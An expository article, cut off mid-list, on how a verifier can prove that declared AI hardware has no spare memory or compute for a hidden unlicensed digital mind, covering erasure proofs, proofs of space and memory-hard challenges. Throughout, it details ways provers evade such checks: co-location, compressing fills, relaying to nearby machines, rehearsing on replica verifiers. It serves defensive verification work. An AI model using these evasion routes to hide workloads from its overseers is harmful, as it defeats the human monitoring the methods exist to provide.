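# Proving that declared hardware has no spare capacity for hidden workloads

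## What must be shown to rule out a hidden workload?

A computer running one declared task can often run another at the same time. To rule this out on a particular machine, a checker can use a proof of full use, which establishes that the declared work takes up so much of the memory and processors that a forbidden program would have no room to run. The checker does not need to search the machine for the program itself. These methods come from cryptography and computer security, and researchers studying agreements on artificial intelligence have begun to adapt them.

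The forbidden program in this case is an unlicensed digital mind. Suppose the law requires a licence to run one. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) uses the term for AI systems that show enough of these observable traits: goals that stay consistent over time, a stable personality, the ability to act in an environment, the ability to learn, and general intelligence. A brain emulation, which reproduces the internal workings of a brain as well as its outward behaviour, would also need a licence. The licence is hypothetical, but it resembles a rule in proposals for AI treaties. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya) lists, among the rules that rival states might agree on, a requirement that every AI system be whitelisted before deployment, even for internal use.

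The prover owns and runs the machine, and claims that it runs a certain program and no unlicensed AI. The verifier checks this claim without trusting the prover's hardware or software, so it treats a status report from the machine as just another claim by the prover. The verifier can't simply read out the whole memory, because the prover has secrets to protect, above all the weights (the learned numbers that make up an AI model), and Cankaya assumes a verifier that would steal them if it could.

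One could also look for outward signs of the hidden program. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports that a classifier reading a GPU's electrical current can identify AI training with 97 per cent accuracy on model families it was not trained on. Such methods depend on knowing in advance what either the forbidden or the permitted work looks like. The same study includes an evasion strategy called co-location, in which training runs as a second process beside the declared work and uses the capacity that work leaves spare. A proof of full use tests for the spare capacity itself, so it depends much less on what the second process looks like.

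All of this concerns machines that the verifier knows about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates the undeclared use of declared computer clusters from the use of undeclared clusters, and the two call for quite different methods. Even a perfect proof about a declared machine is no evidence about a secret one. But Baker and colleagues observe that a rational cheat goes wherever detection is least likely. Past a certain strictness, better proofs on declared machines therefore mostly push the cheat towards secret ones.

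### Slack, and why it takes two bounds

Slack is the machine's capacity minus its proven use. Memory and arithmetic each have their own slack, because a machine can use nearly all of one and little of the other. A server that holds a large AI model while waiting for requests has little free memory but plenty of unused arithmetic capacity. A program that repeats a short calculation on a few numbers uses most of the arithmetic capacity and leaves most of the memory free. Memory slack is measured in bytes, and arithmetic slack in operations per second, usually floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), or in total operations over a given period.

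Write *C* for the true capacity, *U* for the proved use and *H* for whatever runs hidden. Hidden work can only use what the proved work does not, so

*H* ≤ *C* − *U*.

The verifier does not know *C*, though. It has at best an upper bound *B*, a figure that the true capacity does not exceed, and from this it follows that

*H* ≤ *C* − *U* ≤ *B* − *U*.

The verifier can rule out a hidden mind when *B* − *U* is less than *m*, the amount needed by the smallest mind that the licence covers.

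The two quantities on the right come from different sources. A protocol between prover and verifier supplies *U*, which is always a lower bound on what the machine uses. A machine can prove that it holds a piece of data by reproducing it on demand, but it has no comparable way to prove that it holds nothing else, because any answer it gives is consistent with its having more memory. Cankaya makes the same point about memory by treating a proof of no free space as a special case of a proof that data is present, the case where the verifier already knows the device's capacity and the data fills it.

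So *B* has to come from another source, such as knowledge of the hardware, and a better protocol can't make up for a bad value. Suppose a prover declares 100 processors with 192 GB of memory each, but each one really has 200 GB. The prover can pass a flawless test of all the declared memory and still keep 800 GB free. The boundary of the machine matters for the same reason. If a server can quickly read its neighbour's memory, the neighbour's free memory belongs in *C* as well.

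Time also matters, in different ways for memory and arithmetic. A proof that memory was full at noon covers only that moment. A hidden workload could have occupied the space at eleven and could return at one, provided a copy was stored elsewhere. Unused arithmetic capacity can't be saved for later, and the verifier has to determine how much was available over the whole period.

### What a running mind needs

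A mind that keeps its goals and learns from events must carry some state over from one moment to the next. In an emulation, this state includes the strengths of the connections between neurons. In a language model, it is the weights and some record of what the model has processed so far. Overwriting this state stops the mind, but if a copy survives, only for as long as the copy takes to load. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* gives the example of a 3 GB model sent over a link limited to 100 kilobytes a second, which takes about eight hours. If the verifier has the memory overwritten every few minutes, the model can never finish loading.

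Arithmetic has no threshold of this kind. A mind that needs *R* operations a second for normal speed and gets only *r* runs at *r*/*R* of normal speed, and stops only when *r* is zero. Large brain simulations today usually run slower than real time. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes a simulation by Lu and colleagues with 86 billion neurons, about the human number, which ran between 65 and 119 times slower than real time on 14,012 GPUs. A mind with 1 per cent of the arithmetic it needs for normal speed would take 100 days to live through one day. A licensing rule would have to specify whether that counts as running, because otherwise the verifier would not know how much spare arithmetic to rule out.

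The third need is communication, chiefly within the machine. A mind spread over many processors depends on constant exchange between them, so it would stop running if the links were cut, however much memory and computing power each processor had. A mind that fits on one processor doesn't need those links. A machine sealed off from the outside world could still house a digital mind, since Shiller would count a system with stable goals, intelligence and autonomy as one even if it had no access to an external world. Sealing the machine would mainly remove the owner's reasons for running such a mind.

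A mind needs both memory to hold its state and processor operations to run, so the verifier only has to deny it one of them. This is why some of the proposed methods deal only with memory and others only with processors. The verifier must keep the free amount of the chosen resource below the mind's minimum for longer than the mind could be paused and still resume.

### How small a mind might be

The minimum differs enormously from one kind of mind to another. For a mouse brain, the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates around 0.1 petaFLOP/s (10^14 operations a second) and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, based on 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron. A single current GPU can do the arithmetic, but the largest that the report mentions holds 288 GB, so the emulation would need at least four of them to have enough memory. These estimates are for fairly simple neuron models, and the report's definition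 of a minimal emulation requires more biological detail than the simplest of them, so the true figure could well be higher. A crude extension to the 86 billion neurons of a human brain, at the same memory per neuron, gives 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes.

At the low end of the scale, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* supposes that a verifier might want to exclude a 1 GB language model. By a common rule of thumb, such a model does about two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. With a billion one-byte parameters and ten tokens a second, that is 2 × 10^10 operations a second, about 5,000 times less than the mouse. A model this small may not be a mind. On Shiller's criteria, a system that gives intelligent answers but has no stable goals, perception or personality would not qualify strongly as one. The 1 GB model still indicates how little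 computation a hidden workload might need if the licence covers small systems too.

The rack of 100 processors, with 192 GB each, has 19,200 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory mounted beside an AI processor. That model would occupy 1/19,200 of it, or about 0.005 per cent. A proof that covers 99 per cent of the memory would leave 192 GB free, enough for 192 such models. The table gives the same calculation for proofs that cover other shares of the memory, assuming in the verifier's favour that the rack's capacity is known exactly.

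| Share of memory proved full | Memory slack | 1 GB models that fit | Mouse emulation (1–2 TB) | Workload needing half the rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9,600 GB | 9,600 | fits | just fits |
| 95% | 960 GB | 960 | just excluded | excluded |
| 99% | 192 GB | 192 | excluded | excluded |
| 99.99% | 1.92 GB | 1 | excluded | excluded |
| 99.995% | 0.96 GB | 0 | excluded | excluded |

The workload that needs half the rack's memory is easy to rule out, because any proof that accounts for more than 50 per cent of the memory excludes it. If the proof accounts for 99 per cent, the verifier could have underestimated the rack's memory by more than 9,000 GB and the conclusion would still hold. For the 1 GB model, an error of 1 GB in the capacity figure would be enough to invalidate the conclusion.

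It helps if the verifier checks each processor separately rather than the rack as a whole. Suppose each processor proves that 99.5 per cent of its own memory is full. Each then has 0.96 GB left, which is too little to hold the model, although the rack as a whole still has 96 GB free. But this argument works only if the model cannot be split across processors, which again depends on the links between them.

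Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to the use of thousands of AI chips over several months, and note that small deployments could hide within the margins of error of physical sensors. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* treats accounting for 95 per cent of computation as enough, because it aims to slow the training of frontier models and assumes that a cheating state may have about 5 per cent of its chips in secret facilities anyway. Both standards are far too loose for a licence for small minds; on the rack above, for example, 5 per cent of the memory is 960 GB.

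Checking for spare memory hardly helps to rule out a hidden mind that shares a model with the declared program. Shiller mentions that one model on one cluster might hold conversations as a hundred different virtual friends. If the declared program already keeps a model in memory, an undeclared mind built on the same model needs no second copy of the weights, only its own record of past events and a share of the computation. Cankaya regards a similar violation, the covert use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose, as the hardest to detect. To rule out such cases, the verifier has to know what the declared program was doing as well as how much memory it filled.

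### Commitments, samples and the covert adversary

Nearly all the methods rely on a few shared tools, including hash functions. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, and for a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that give the same one. A prover can therefore give the verifier the hash of a record today and the record itself next month. The verifier then hashes the record and checks that the result matches the earlier hash. That earlier hash, called a commitment, ties the prover to one version of the record while revealing almost nothing about its contents, as long as the record is too long or too random to guess.

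In Cankaya's design, devices on the data centre's network cables hash the traffic as it passes, and only the hashes leave the building. Later the verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and the prover must supply the matching data to a sealed checking environment. If the data is missing or gives a different hash, the prover fails. This stops the prover from rewriting the record after learning which parts the verifier will examine, but it doesn't guarantee that the record was true to begin with.

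Random sampling keeps the number of checks down. If a fraction *q* of the items is false and the verifier checks *k* of them at random, it finds at least one false item with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. Suppose the prover has promised to fill the rack's memory with known data but has secretly used part of the space for something else, and cannot rebuild the missing data in time to answer. If half the data is missing, five checks expose the prover with a probability of 97 per cent. If one per cent is missing, it takes about 300 checks to reach 95 per cent. If the prover has freed only enough space for the single 1 GB model, it takes roughly 57,500. That is a reasonable number of short reads for a computer, but halving the size of the hidden model roughly doubles the number of checks needed.

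Sampling always leaves some chance that a hidden workload goes undetected. Whether a verifier can accept that chance depends on the kind of adversary it faces. *Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing* (2023) compares the standard cryptographic models of adversaries. A semi-honest adversary follows the protocol, while a malicious one may deviate from it in any way, and the protocol must withstand every attempt. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) added a covert adversary, who may also deviate in any way but does not want to get caught, so the protocol need only detect cheating with some fixed probability. *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) calls that probability the deterrence factor.

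Cankaya adopts this model for AI treaties and says it works only if the probability of detection times the penalty for getting caught exceeds the expected gain. If the probability of detection is 95 per cent, the penalty need only be slightly larger than the gain, but at one per cent it must be more than a hundred times the gain. Repeated checks help the verifier because a cheater has to escape detection every time. If the checks were independent, a weekly check with a 10 per cent chance of catching a given violation would have a more than 99 per cent chance of catching it within a year.

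The checks may not be independent. Cankaya concedes that an attacker can rehearse on a replica of the verification system and use only what has worked there, so a trick that beats one check may beat all fifty-two. He also worries that a prover who can plausibly blame a mismatched hash on a cosmic ray that flipped a bit has less to fear from detection. He proposes testing the system for its typical false alarms beforehand and agreeing on a procedure of escalating disclosure that ends in a finding of either fault or malice. A licensing authority may have to persuade a court, so it would also benefit from a check that produces evidence of cheating an outsider could examine. Cryptographers have built protocols with this property for the covert model. These protocols don't help a mind that has already run by the time the evidence comes in, so a legislator who wants to prevent such minds from running,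 and not only to punish their owners, would have to set the detection probability with prevention in mind.

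## How can a machine prove that its memory is full?

The simplest way to show that a memory has no free space is to fill it with random data and ask for the data back. Perito and Tsudik proposed this in 2010, in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, for cheap sensors that might carry malicious software. Their verifier has the sensor overwrite everything it can store, which removes any malicious program without having to find it, and then loads fresh software. They called the overwriting step a proof of secure erasure. Erasure here means that the sensor no longer has a copy of the old contents it could run, though a laboratory might still find traces of them in the chips.

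### Random fill sent by the verifier

Suppose the device can store *n* bits. The verifier sends *n* random bits, and the device writes them into its memory and sends them all back only after the last one has arrived. If they come back intact, the device held *n* random bits between the two transmissions, so it had no room for anything else during that time.

Filling the memory with random data works because random data can almost never be compressed by much. An *n*-bit fill has 2^*n* possible values, but there are fewer than 2^(*n*−*r*) descriptions shorter than *n* − *r* bits, so the chance that a random fill has such a description is below 2^−*r*. To keep a 1 GB model in the same memory, a prover would have to shorten the fill by 8 billion bits, and no amount of computing power makes that likely.

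The argument fails for data that can be compressed. Husain, Ko and colleagues (2012), in *Almost Universal Hash Families are also Storage Enforcing*, observe that a verifier can never force a prover to store more than the shortest program that reproduces the data. Ordinary software can usually be compressed. Perito and Tsudik mention attacks on earlier checking schemes in which the device compressed its legitimate code, put malicious code in the freed space, and still correctly answered questions about the original.

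Sending everything back doubles the traffic, so Perito and Tsudik have the device return a short keyed digest instead, which depends on both the data and a key. The key is the last 128 or more bits of the fill. The device can't start calculating the digest until it has the key, so it must store everything that comes before. With an ordinary hash, it could process each piece of data on arrival and then discard it. Husain and colleagues showed that much lighter hash functions also work, provided the verifier picks one at random from a suitable family and reveals its choice only after the device has stored the data.

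Sending the fill to the device still takes time. On a sensor with 644 KB of memory, the transmission took about 59 seconds, and computing the keyed digest took another 28 to 95 seconds, depending on the function. For the rack of 100 AI processors, with 19,200 GB of memory, the transmission would take about 26 minutes over a 100-gigabit link. It would take six years over a link of 100 kilobytes a second, a limit a verifier might impose to stop anyone from reloading a hidden model.

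Perito and Tsudik found a way to use some of this traffic to install software. The verifier encrypts the software and sends the encrypted version as the fill. Without the key, it looks random, so the device has to store all of it. Once the device passes the test, the verifier releases the key and the device decrypts the software in place. A licensing authority would need a copy of the declared program to do this, and an AI company that guards its weights would be unlikely to provide one.

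### Fill generated from a short seed

A verifier who can't send gigabytes can send a short seed and have the device generate the fill. An ordinary pseudorandom generator won't work for this, because if the device can compute any block of the fill directly from the seed, it can leave its memory empty and produce each block when the verifier asks for it. Perito and Tsudik raise this objection to an earlier scheme for sensor networks. The verifier needs a fill that takes a lot of computation to recompute as soon as part of it is missing.

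*One-Time Computable Self-erasing Functions* (Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs, 2011) describes functions that have a short description but need a large amount of memory to compute on any input. In the preprint *One-time Computable and Uncomputable Functions* (Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs, 2010), a device with storage *s* can't compute the function, but one with slightly more can. A correct output therefore shows that the device had the memory.

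The drawback is the running time, which grows with the square of the memory size (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025, *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*). A memory of 137 GB holds 2^32 blocks of 32 bytes. The square of 2^32 is about 2 × 10^19, so at a billion hash evaluations a second the computation would take about 600 years.

These schemes and their successors use a technique called graph labelling. The graph is a set of numbered nodes joined by arrows, with no loops. Every node gets a label, which is the hash of the node's number together with the labels of all the nodes that have arrows into it:

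label(*v*) = *h*(*v*, label(*v*₁), …, label(*v*_d)).

For example, a graph might have four nodes, with arrows from 1 to 2, from 1 and 2 to 3, and from 2 and 3 to 4. Each node's label is the hash of its number and the labels of the nodes with arrows into it. Node 1 has no incoming arrows, so its label is *h*(1), while node 4's label is the hash of the number 4 and the labels of nodes 2 and 3. Nobody can compute the last label without first computing the earlier ones. The verifier's seed selects the hash function, so the labels are new every time and the device can't compute them in advance.

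To find out how much memory a graph requires, cryptographers play a pebbling game on it. A pebble on a node means the node's label is in memory. A player may put a pebble on a node only if every node with an arrow into it has one, and may remove a pebble at any time. The largest number of pebbles on the graph at once is the memory used, and the number of placements is the computing time. The four-node graph needs three pebbles, because a player with only two can cover nodes 1 and 2 but has none left for node 3.

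The shape of the graph determines how much memory a cheating prover can save. In a simple chain, where each node has one arrow from the node before it, a prover can keep every tenth label, free 90 per cent of the memory, and rebuild any missing label with at most nine hashes. The verifier therefore needs a depth-robust graph, in which long paths remain whichever labels the prover keeps.

*Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) uses a strong form of this property. Let *m* be the number of labels the device must store at the end. If a cheating device keeps only *s* labels, whichever nodes they come from, then at least *m* − *s* of the nodes whose labels it should hold are each at the end of a path of length at least *γ* with no stored labels. To produce any of those labels, the device must compute at least *γ* hashes in sequence,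 and more processors don't help because each hash needs the result of the one before.

The verifier then asks for randomly chosen labels, one per round, and rejects late answers. If the deadline leaves time for fewer than *γ* hashes, a cheating prover can answer only for labels it could produce from storage, and it passes *r* rounds with probability at most about (*s*/*m*)^*r*. Because the seed describes the entire fill, the fill is highly compressible in the sense of Husain and colleagues, and only the deadline stops the prover from storing just the seed.

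The device must also be able to generate the fill with little working memory, because any memory needed only for the calculation could hold something else. The graph that Bursuc and colleagues built lets the device overwrite old labels with new ones as it goes, so it needs only a small constant amount of extra memory. They build the graph recursively by joining two copies of a smaller graph with networks that provide many separate paths between them. Their test program took 3.4 KB, which would be a serious loss on a small sensor but is negligible on an AI processor.

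For the 137 GB memory, the paper's formula gives about 2,100 hashes per stored label, so computing all the labels would take two and a half hours at a billion hashes a second. The paper also describes a lighter version that needs about 46 hashes per label and would take a little over three minutes. But in its worked example of this version, recomputing a missing label takes only about 16 sequential hashes. A processor that does 100 million sequential hashes a second would finish in 0.16 microseconds, well within any practical deadline. With the full graph and the same memory, that processor would need at least 43 seconds to recompute a missing label. On fast hardware, the verifier would therefore have to choose a deeper graph than the lightest version uses.

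How much of the memory the proof covers depends on what the adversary is assumed to be able to do. Bursuc and colleagues get their best result for an adversary that may compress and mix labels freely but never guesses, either when it calls the hash function or when it answers. If the adversary may also guess, the proof treats each label as log₂ *m* + log₂ *q* bits shorter than it is, where *m* is the number of labels and *q* is the number of hashes the adversary can compute before the deadline. For 256-bit labels with *m* = 2^32 and *q* = 2^16, the reduction is 48 bits per label. There is then no guarantee for 19 per cent of the memory, or 26 GB out of 137 GB.

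Nobody has shown that a cheat could free this space, and Bursuc and colleagues list closing the gap as future work. Longer labels would shrink the loss in theory, but a real hash function produces a long output from a fixed-size internal state, so a prover could store that state instead of the label.

Gil-Pons and colleagues ran seven erasure protocols on three microcontrollers connected to a laptop by Bluetooth. The table gives the total time in seconds for six of the protocols, each with the fastest hash function for the device. Bursuc and colleagues designed the protocols with timed rounds and also adapted Perito and Tsudik's random fill to use timed rounds.

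| Protocol | Share of memory erased | 25 MHz device, 2 KB | 16 MHz device, 2 KB | 48 MHz device, 8 KB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent fill, keyed digest (2010) | all, without formal proof | 2.9 | 2.4 | 23.2 |
| Sent fill, timed rounds (2024) | 90% | 6.8 | 6.8 | 29.7 |
| Generated fill, quadratic cost (2011) | all | 10.0 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Generated fill, Karvelas and Kiayias (2014) | 1/32 | 16.7 | 5.1 | 1.3 |
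| Generated fill, full graph (2024) | 90% | 31.1 | 13.3 | 8.7 |
| Generated fill, light graph (2024) | 90% | 18.3 | 9.3 | 7.2 |

The seventh protocol, from *Secure erasure and code update in legacy sensors* (Karame and Li, 2015), was meant to improve on the 2010 protocol but took almost exactly as long. Sending the fill was fastest on the two slower devices. On the third, which has a built-in hashing circuit and a more complex Bluetooth connection, generating the fill was up to eighteen times faster.

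These results don't carry over directly to a data centre. The quadratic protocol does well here only because the memories are tiny. A 100-gigabit link could deliver 137 GB in 11 seconds, far sooner than a processor could label the full graph at a billion hashes a second. The case for generated fill on AI servers therefore depends mainly on how much traffic the verifier can allow into the building. Trials on such hardware have begun and must handle several kinds of memory in the same machine.

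### Proofs of space

A proof of erasure shows only that the memory was full at some moment. In *Proofs of Space*, Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues wanted evidence that storage stays set aside over time. In their example, an email service requires 100 GB of disk space for every address to keep spammers from registering thousands of them. The service checks now and then that the user still has the space set aside. It must be able to do this with very little memory or computation, even if the user stores terabytes.

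In their construction, the prover labels a graph, then builds a Merkle tree by hashing the labels in pairs, hashing the results in pairs, and so on until one value is left. The prover sends this value, called the root, to the verifier as a commitment to all the labels. To reveal a label later, the prover sends it with the neighbouring hashes on the way to the root, 32 of them for 2^32 labels, and the verifier recomputes the root. The verifier doesn't have to label the graph itself, whereas in the protocol of Bursuc and colleagues it would have to do so to know the right answers.

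The verifier must make sure the committed labels are genuine, so it picks some at random and checks that each is the hash of its predecessors. A prover with many false labels fails, but one that has replaced a small share of its labels with zeros may pass, and it doesn't need to store the zeros.

No proof of space can force the prover to keep the data at all times, because the prover can delete everything except the seed and rebuild the fill before the next test. The definition therefore requires that a prover almost certainly fail if it stores less than a given amount between tests and works for less than a given time during a test. Slow generation helps a licensing authority. If the fill takes two and a half hours to rebuild and the tests come unannounced, a prover that clears the memory to run a hidden mind will probably be caught without the fill.

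How much computation a prover needs to replace storage depends heavily on the scheme's design. Dziembowski and colleagues discuss a simple scheme in which the verifier sends a scrambled permutation of *N* values, and the prover stores a table that gives, for any output, the input that produced it. The prover can answer without the whole table, even though it appears necessary, because general methods can invert a permutation with only about √*N* stored values and √*N* steps. If the full table had 4.3 billion entries, a cheating prover could store about 65,000 values instead and do about 65,000 steps of work for each question.

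Graph labelling prevents such a collapse, though the guarantees hold only up to constant factors. For one family of graphs, Dziembowski and colleagues prove that a cheating prover needs storage proportional to *N*/log *N*, however long it works. For another, they prove that it must either store some fixed fraction of *N* or spend time proportional to *N* on every test, but they don't show that this fraction is close to one. The Merkle tree also takes nearly as much space as the labels, and a prover could leave out its lowest levels and recompute them with a few hashes when asked.

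This loss is tolerable for a currency that rewards disk space, one of the uses they had in mind, because every participant can save by about the same factor. In a proof of erasure, though, a hidden program could sit in the space that the proof doesn't cover. Bursuc and colleagues reject the earlier graph protocols for this reason. They point out that Karvelas and Kiayias brought the amount of computation far below quadratic in 2014 but could prove the erasure of only 1/32 of the memory. On a processor with 192 GB, that proof would cover 6 GB and leave 186 GB unverified.

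The name "proofs of space" has caused some confusion because Ateniese and colleagues also used it in 2014. Their proofs guarantee only that the prover used the space at some point, either while preparing or while answering. Dziembowski and colleagues point out that this is enough to prove erasure but not lasting storage. They also mention catalytic memory, where a computation borrows space full of someone else's data and restores it afterwards, as an example of using space without erasing the data in it.

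All these graph results treat the hash function as a random oracle, an idealised function whose values are completely random and can be learned only by querying it. No real hash function is like this. *A Complexity-Theoretic Approach to Proofs of Space* (Ball and Guan, August 2026) showed how to do without this idealisation. It starts from two properties that a generated fill must have. A short seed must expand into the fill given a long time *T*, but no description even slightly shorter than the fill may expand into it within a short time *t*. Complexity theorists say that such strings have high computational depth.

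Ball and Guan construct a function that produces such strings, based on an assumption from complexity theory. The assumption is roughly that some exponential-time problems can't be solved much faster, even by a machine that may guess and then check its guesses. The verifier sends a random seed, and the prover spends the long time *T* computing the fill. The prover then stores the fill, its Merkle tree and a short proof that it computed both correctly. Later the verifier asks for random positions and accepts only answers that arrive within a time limit shorter than *t*. Because the short proof covers the entire tree, a prover can't include a few false labels as it could in the older construction.

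The strength of the guarantee depends on the tools used for the short proof. With a powerful tool called a succinct non-interactive argument, a cheat needs (1 − o(1))*N* bits of storage, so the share of memory left uncovered shrinks towards zero as *N* grows. Under weaker and more widely accepted assumptions, the guarantee falls to *N*^(1/*c*) bits for some constant *c*. If *c* were 2, a proof for 192 GB would guarantee only about 155 kilobytes. Ball and Guan stress that they wanted to show what is possible in principle and did not aim for a practical protocol. The o(1) term can't be used to calculate how much of a specific 192 GB processor's memory would remain uncovered.

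### How many challenges the verifier needs

If a fraction *d* of the fill is missing and the prover can't rebuild it in time, *k* random challenges all miss the gap with probability (1 − *d*)^*k*. For small *d*, a verifier needs about 4.6/*d* challenges for a 99 per cent chance of finding the gap. For the 1 GB model on the rack, *d* is about 0.005 per cent, so the verifier needs about 92,000 challenges.

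The same formula explains the 90 per cent in the table. Gil-Pons and colleagues used 71 rounds, which they say is enough to guarantee that share with a one-in-a-thousand chance of error. They considered the hundreds of rounds needed for 99 per cent too inefficient. Bursuc and colleagues calculate that a 6 KB program on a 100 KB device requires 112 rounds at the same error rate. Perito and Tsudik apply the formula to a sensor with 51 of its 5,120 memory blocks missing. They give a detection probability of 99.94 per cent for 512 checks, but this seems to be a slip, as the formula gives 99.4 per cent.

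Whether 92,000 rounds are too many depends on the connection. Bursuc and colleagues estimate that 128 rounds over Bluetooth would take about ten seconds, so 92,000 would take about two hours. On a data-centre link with ten microseconds per round, they would take about one second. The verifier can also test each of the 100 processors separately. A 1 GB model takes up 0.52 per cent of one processor's memory, so 882 challenges would find the gap with 99 per cent probability. Since the verifier doesn't know which processor to suspect, it has to challenge all of them, which takes about 88,000 challenges in total, but the processors can answer in parallel.

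The guarantee also depends on block size. For random fill sent by the verifier, the multi-round bound that Bursuc and colleagues prove does not rule out a shortfall of roughly one bit per block. With 256-bit blocks, that is 0.4 per cent of the memory, or 0.75 GB on a 192 GB processor, enough to hold most of the 1 GB model. With 4 KB blocks, it is about 6 MB.

Instead of sampling, a verifier could ask for a keyed digest of the entire memory, which would almost certainly be wrong if any part was missing. This works well for random fill, because a prover can't recreate lost random bits however long it has. With generated fill, the prover could rebuild what it had thrown away in the time it takes to digest the whole memory. Short questions about single blocks leave it much less time, which is why the newer protocols use them even though they require many rounds. Memory-hard functions, which force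 a prover to use a lot of memory throughout a long calculation, address the same problem in a different way.

### Help from outside

All of this assumes that the device answers from its own memory. If it can reach another computer, it can pass the fill on as it arrives, forward the verifier's questions, and return the other computer's answers while its own memory holds something else. Perito and Tsudik therefore assume that the device communicates only with the verifier during the test, and suggest jamming its radio to make sure. Husain and colleagues also assume that it has no access to external storage.

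Perito and Tsudik also assume that nobody has altered the hardware. That was reasonable when the threat was malicious software on an honest owner's sensor. But in the licensing case the owner is the suspect and might have installed memory that the verifier's capacity figure *B* does not include.

An alternative to cutting off the device's communications is to time its answers so tightly that outside help would arrive too late. Jakobsson and Johansson did this in 2010 with memory-printing, a method for finding malware on mobile phones. It fills the phone's memory and times the calculation, taking into account how long the phone would need to use external memory or a wireless link. A phone that kept part of the fill elsewhere would answer late. Perito and Tsudik object that the method's security depends on details such as the access time of a particular flash chip, which makes it hard to prove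 anything general about the method or adapt it to other devices.

Trujillo-Rasua's *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) uses distance bounding, which measures a message's round-trip time to set an upper limit on how far away the answering device can be. Its proof relies on an abstract model of messages that can't represent how many bits a cheating device has stored or how likely it is to succeed. Bursuc and colleagues later noticed that a device could exploit this limitation. Earlier challenges ruled out some later ones, so the device could discard data it no longer needed as the test went on.

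The protocols of Bursuc and colleagues avoid this by drawing every challenge independently from the entire fill. In their model, the device has a conspirator with unlimited memory and computing power. The two may communicate freely before the test and between rounds, and the conspirator may even choose new contents for the device's memory each round. But the conspirator is too far away to act between a challenge and the answer. The device only has to look up a stored block, which takes very little time, so the verifier can set the deadline close to the signal's round-trip time.

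In a data centre, though, a computer that helps another one cheat may be only a few metres away, in the next rack. Light travels 150 metres and back in one microsecond, so a deadline that excludes a machine that close would have to be accurate to tens of nanoseconds. The time a processor takes to read its own memory can vary by more than that. Timing can rule out help from a computer in another city, but to rule out help from nearby machines, the verifier has to disconnect them or fill their memories at the same time, so that none of them has room for another machine's data.

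## What do memory-hard challenges prove?

A memory-hard function is a calculation that needs a lot of memory to finish on time. *Stronger Key Derivation Via Sequential Memory-Hard Functions* (Percival, 2009) introduced these functions to protect passwords. Someone who steals a file of hashed passwords has to guess them one by one, and custom chips make each guess very cheap if it takes only arithmetic. Memory costs about the same on any hardware, so the chips lose most of their advantage if each guess also needs a large block of memory.

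Percival defined a function as memory-hard if the memory used multiplied by the running time is large, and parallel processors can't make this product much smaller (recounted in Alwen, Blocki and Pietrzak, *Sustained Space Complexity*, 2017). A licensing authority could use such a function as a timed challenge by sending an unpredictable random input and accepting the output only if it came back before a deadline.

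### How scrypt fills and reads its table

Percival's own function is called scrypt, and the part of it that uses memory is a procedure called ROMix. Percival and Josefsson (2016), in *The scrypt Password-Based Key Derivation Function*, specify it in two stages. The machine starts by filling a table of *N* entries. It hashes the input *B* over and over and stores each result:

*V*₀ = *B*, *V*₁ = *h*(*V*₀), *V*₂ = *h*(*V*₁), …, *V*_(*N*−1) = *h*(*V*_(*N*−2)).

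One more hash gives a value *X*. The machine then repeats the following step *N* times, where ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit:

*j* = *X* mod *N*, then *X* ← *h*(*X* ⊕ *V*_*j*).

The final *X* is the output. Each position *j* depends on the current *X*, so the machine can't determine which entry it will need until it has finished the previous step.

Suppose the table has eight entries, *V*₀ to *V*₇. An honest prover computes eight hashes to fill the table and eight more to read it, 16 in all. A prover who wants to save memory stores only *V*₀, *V*₂, *V*₄ and *V*₆. When a step calls for a missing entry, such as *V*₅, the prover computes it by hashing *V*₄ once. About half the reads need this extra hash, so halving the memory raises the total from 16 hashes to about 20, an increase of about 25 per cent.

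A prover who keeps every *k*-th entry computes (*k* − 1)/2 extra hashes per read on average. The table below applies this to scrypt's usual 1 KiB entries and *N* = 1,048,576, for a total of 1 GiB of memory. The figures are based on a million hashes a second and include only the time spent hashing.

| Share of the table kept | Memory | Time to the correct output |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 GiB | 2.10 seconds |
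| 99% | 1,014 MiB | 2.11 seconds |
| 1/2 | 512 MiB | 2.6 seconds |
| 1/10 | 102 MiB | 6.8 seconds |
| 1/1,000 | 1 MiB | 9 minutes |
| Only the first entry | about 1 KiB | 6.4 days |

Blocki and Holman (2025), in *Data-Dependent Memory-Hard Functions*, state that scrypt can run in any space *s* of at least two entries in time proportional to *N*²/*s*. Without a deadline, a correct output is therefore no evidence that the machine used much memory.

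Even with a deadline, the verifier has to know the prover's speed accurately. To rule out a prover that stores only half the table, it must set the deadline less than 25 per cent above the honest running time, and a prover with an undisclosed circuit that hashes 25 per cent faster would still meet that deadline. Small omissions are even harder to catch. If one table filled a 192 GB processor, a prover could make room for a 1 GB model by leaving out 0.52 per cent of the entries, and the calculation would take only 0.26 per cent longer. The depth-robust graphs used for proofs of erasure are much better at exposing small omissions, because recomputing a missing label can take a long chain of hashes rather than the single hash needed in scrypt.

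An honest machine doesn't use all of the table's space from the start either. Halfway through the filling stage, half of it is still free. Over the whole run, the table averages three quarters of its final size.

### Cumulative and sustained memory

Let *m*ᵢ be the memory in use at step *i* of a calculation that takes *t* steps. Cryptographers use three measures of its memory cost:

- space-time complexity, *t* · max *m*ᵢ
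- cumulative memory complexity, *m*₁ + *m*₂ + … + *m*_*t*
- sustained space complexity at level *s*, the number of steps in which *m*ᵢ ≥ *s*

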